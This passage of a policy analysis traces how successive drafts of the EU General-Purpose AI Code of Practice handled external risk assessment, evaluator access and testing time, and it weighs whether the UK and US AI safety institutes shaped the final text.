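| December 2024 | Only for risks that met one of two conditions | The AI Office, government bodies and other qualified assessors |
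| March 2025 | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe | Independent external assessors |
| July 2025 | Required for each systemic risk, with two exemptions | Qualified independent external evaluators |

The first version was broad but vague. In the passage The Decoder quotes, the drafters wanted the testing to follow AI Office guidance where available and to "provide assurance to external actors". They added that outsiders might also review the signatory's own evidence.

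According to the second draft, developers objected that there were still too few qualified assessors, that the work could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the measure might in effect force them to get approval before a release. Other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft.

The drafters responded by limiting the duty to two situations. In one, the signatory couldn't show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the EU market. In the other, it lacked the expertise or information to assess the risk itself, for example because that required sensitive national security information. The exemption for a signatory that searches in good faith and finds nobody also appeared in this draft or earlier. The drafters justified the new limits with their reading of recital 114 of the AI Act, which leaves room for internal testing.

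The second situation would have suited the UK and US institutes well, because government bodies are among the few that can test for risks involving secret information. The drafters also wrote that assessors could include "government bodies" that were recognised by the AI Office or met the same criteria as anyone else. They explained that the text allowed mutual recognition of results "across international government bodies and external assessors", and that assessors did not have to be based in the EU.

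This passage leaves little doubt that in December 2024 the drafters wanted foreign government testers to be eligible as evaluators, and they almost certainly had the UK and US institutes in mind. It is some of the best evidence that the institutes' testing affected a draft of the code. But it affected who could do the testing, not the method, and the final definition of an independent external evaluator doesn't mention government bodies. The drafters may have thought the general wording covered them, or may have decided against giving governments a special place. The public explanations don't show which.

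In March, the third draft made outside assessment the default again. Its commitments required signatories to obtain it before putting a model on the market "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies AI's effects on society, welcomed changes that made it harder for companies to exclude themselves, but thought the safeguards as a whole were much weaker than in the first draft.

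The argument over assessment continued until the end of the drafting. *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, reports that tech industry bodies still had "serious issues" with the third draft and called its external risk assessments "burdensome". On 20 March 2025, the European think tank interface (2025) described mandatory assessment before release as "fiercely contested" and urged the drafters to require it.

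The final rule looks like a compromise between these groups. Outside testing remained the default, as civil society groups had wanted, but developers got exemptions for models that add little risk and for cases where they search for an outside evaluator and can't find one. Both exemptions address complaints developers made after the first draft. The institutes' experience isn't needed to explain the final rule, though it may have helped persuade the drafters that outside testing was practical.

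The post-release rules were less contentious. Few participants objected to them in the first draft, and in December the drafters mainly added detail. They proposed that assessors get access within 30 days of a request and be allowed to publish after a 60-day notification period. The final text is more favourable to evaluators, because a signatory can delay publication for at most 30 business days in ordinary cases, or about 42 calendar days. No institute document discussed above contains either figure.

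### Access and time

The second draft committed signatories only to work "towards" giving more evaluators "grey- and white-box access", meaning partial or full access to a model's internals. They would weigh the benefits against the security risks. Casper and colleagues and the rest of the research literature use the same terms. The commitment also implies that most evaluators didn't yet have such access, so the drafters can't simply have been recording the access the institutes received.

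The December access rule doesn't list activations or gradients, and it mentions logits only as one aid to elicitation. The drafters added detail in the third draft, in March, where they say they clarified the kinds of access and tried to make it "even more explicit" that signatories should give deeper access only where strictly necessary. The final text has the weaker qualifier "as appropriate". The drafters don't attribute the March change to anyone, but developers would be the most natural source of security concerns of this kind.

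The third draft also added criteria for the experience that evaluation teams should have. The drafters wanted the criteria to suit signatories of all sizes without harming research teams that were already performing well. This aim sounds like a response to company feedback and gives no reason to think the criteria came from an institute's hiring rules.

The drafters' reason for specifying 20 business days was equally practical. They wanted to explain what "enough time" meant and give "concrete guidance" while keeping the requirement proportionate. They named no source for the figure. The UK institute's estimates of how long its tests took had been public for eight weeks when the December draft came out without any number. This is slight evidence that the estimates weren't the source. The timing of the institutes' joint reports fits better. Those reports described the limits of short tests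 in November and December, and the drafters added a figure for testing time in the next draft.

Another addition from March, an example of when a model counts as stable, fits the institutes' experience more closely. It says that scores on general benchmarks should no longer change significantly between versions, and neither should core functions "such as tool calling". In December, the institutes had reported tool problems with their early version of o1. The second draft contains nothing like this example, so both the subject and the timing match.

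This is a better candidate for influence than the 20 business days, because it addresses a specific problem that the institutes had just described in public. The evidence isn't conclusive, because OpenAI could have explained the trouble with o1 as well as the institutes could. Developers see many unfinished versions of their own models, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) announced workshops with them for the week of 20 January 2025, between the two drafts.

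### The sources the drafters named

The drafters cited quite a few sources in the second draft.

| Subject | Sources named |
|---|---|
| Choosing which risks count as systemic | The G7's Hiroshima code of conduct, the interim international scientific report, and reports from a UN advisory body and the OECD |
| Security of model weights | RAND's security levels, several NIST cybersecurity standards and ISO/IEC 27001 |
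| Responsibility for risk within a company | The Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines model |
| Outside input into release decisions | The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit |
| Sharing evaluation tools and advice | The International Network, as an organisation that could help |
| How to run an evaluation | None |

Among the risk documents, the interim scientific report has the closest ties to an institute. But two of the code's drafters, Bengio and Privitera, had led the work on it, so the drafters did not need an institute to tell them about it.

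The drafters cite NIST several times, always for cybersecurity, and give the numbers of individual security controls. These standards aren't the US institute's work on AI, so citing them is not evidence of its influence. The citations do show that the drafters were willing to refer to an American agency in detail when they wanted signatories to follow its advice.

In both the second and third drafts, for example, the drafters named "Outcome 3.VIII" of the Seoul commitments as a source for the duty to disclose outside input into release decisions. A version of this duty survives in Measure 1.1. This example fits the Ada Lovelace Institute's complaint that the code was largely drawing on companies' existing practices and on voluntary international agreements.

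The International Network had a more relevant role in the December draft than in the final text. In its measure on sharing tools and best practices, the December draft listed the Network as an example of a public organisation that the AI Office might designate to help developers share what they knew about evaluation. In the final text of July 2025, the Network's only role is as a possible source of information about risks, in Measure 2.1. But even the December draft treated the Network as a way to spread methods among companies, not as the author of the code's methods.

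The most important mention of the institutes is in the drafting principles of the second and third drafts, where the drafters say they will take account of international approaches, "including standards or metrics developed by AI Safety Institutes, or standard-setting organisations". Article 56(1) of the AI Act doesn't mention institutes, so the drafters chose the example themselves. This passage is the clearest public statement that they meant to consider the institutes' technical work.

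It doesn't identify any standard or metric, and drafters can take a document into account and then decide not to use it. The drafters also had few institute standards to adopt at the time. The UK institute's October paper made no firm recommendations, and NIST's guide was still a draft.

Commitment 10 cites no institute document, perhaps because no institute had published a scale for the quality of evaluations. Most citations elsewhere give signatories something they can be measured against. RAND's report, for example, sets out levels of security, so the drafters could tell signatories to reach the third level. The drafters might have learned a great deal from the UK paper and still had no practical reason to cite it.

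The lack of citations doesn't favour the competing explanations much either, because Commitment 10 cites no research paper or company safety policy. If it counts slightly against transfer, the drafting principle probably offsets this, since drafters using institute methods would be more likely to mention institutes among the approaches they considered.

### The consultation record

The drafters counted 427 submissions to the initial consultation, which closed before the first draft, then 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second, for a total of 1,117. The Commission reported more than 1,600 for the whole process, so unless it counted differently, participants sent at least 480 more after the third draft. That was probably the busiest round of comments, and it came before the longest gap between published texts.

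Participants also spoke to the drafters directly. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), a Council of Europe body, reported that each working group expected to meet three times to discuss the drafts. In the meetings after the first draft, the chairs asked questions through interactive polls. These meetings took place in the week of 18 November 2024, when the institutes published their report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the International Network held its first meeting, so people following the field probably had the institutes' work in mind.

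Observers could comment in writing on the second and third drafts, as the drafters say at the start of both. An institute that attended as an observer could therefore have suggested wording, and the drafters might have recorded the resulting change only as a response to "stakeholder feedback". The drafters don't credit an institute for any change, but this possibility makes their silence weaker evidence that institutes had no influence.

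The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which belonged to three of the working groups, was concerned with transparency and fundamental rights and publicly complained that the third draft moved "further away from the spirit of the EU AI Act". Its complaint and the statements from interface, the Ada Lovelace Institute and industry bodies suggest that the public argument was mainly about how much to demand of developers. Technical questions, such as how to elicit a model's abilities, attracted less attention, which would have left the specialists among the drafters freer to rely on their own experience.

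The most useful evidence about those technical choices is probably in records that the Commission and the drafters did not release with the drafts:

- minutes of the workshops with model developers, which the Commission promised to share with plenary participants
- the written survey responses, including any from institutes or governments
- notes and poll results from the working groups
- working versions of the text from the 121 days between the third draft and the final code

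The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) announced more meetings for that final period, with developers, member states, civil society and companies that build on the models. Several details could have entered the code then, such as the five random samples, which the second draft's rules on Model Reports don't include.

EU law lets people request documents that the Commission holds, with exceptions for commercial secrets and other sensitive information. The workshop minutes would be especially valuable, because they could show whether a developer had described how an institute tested its models and had proposed similar terms for the code. They are also the records that developers have the strongest reasons to keep confidential.
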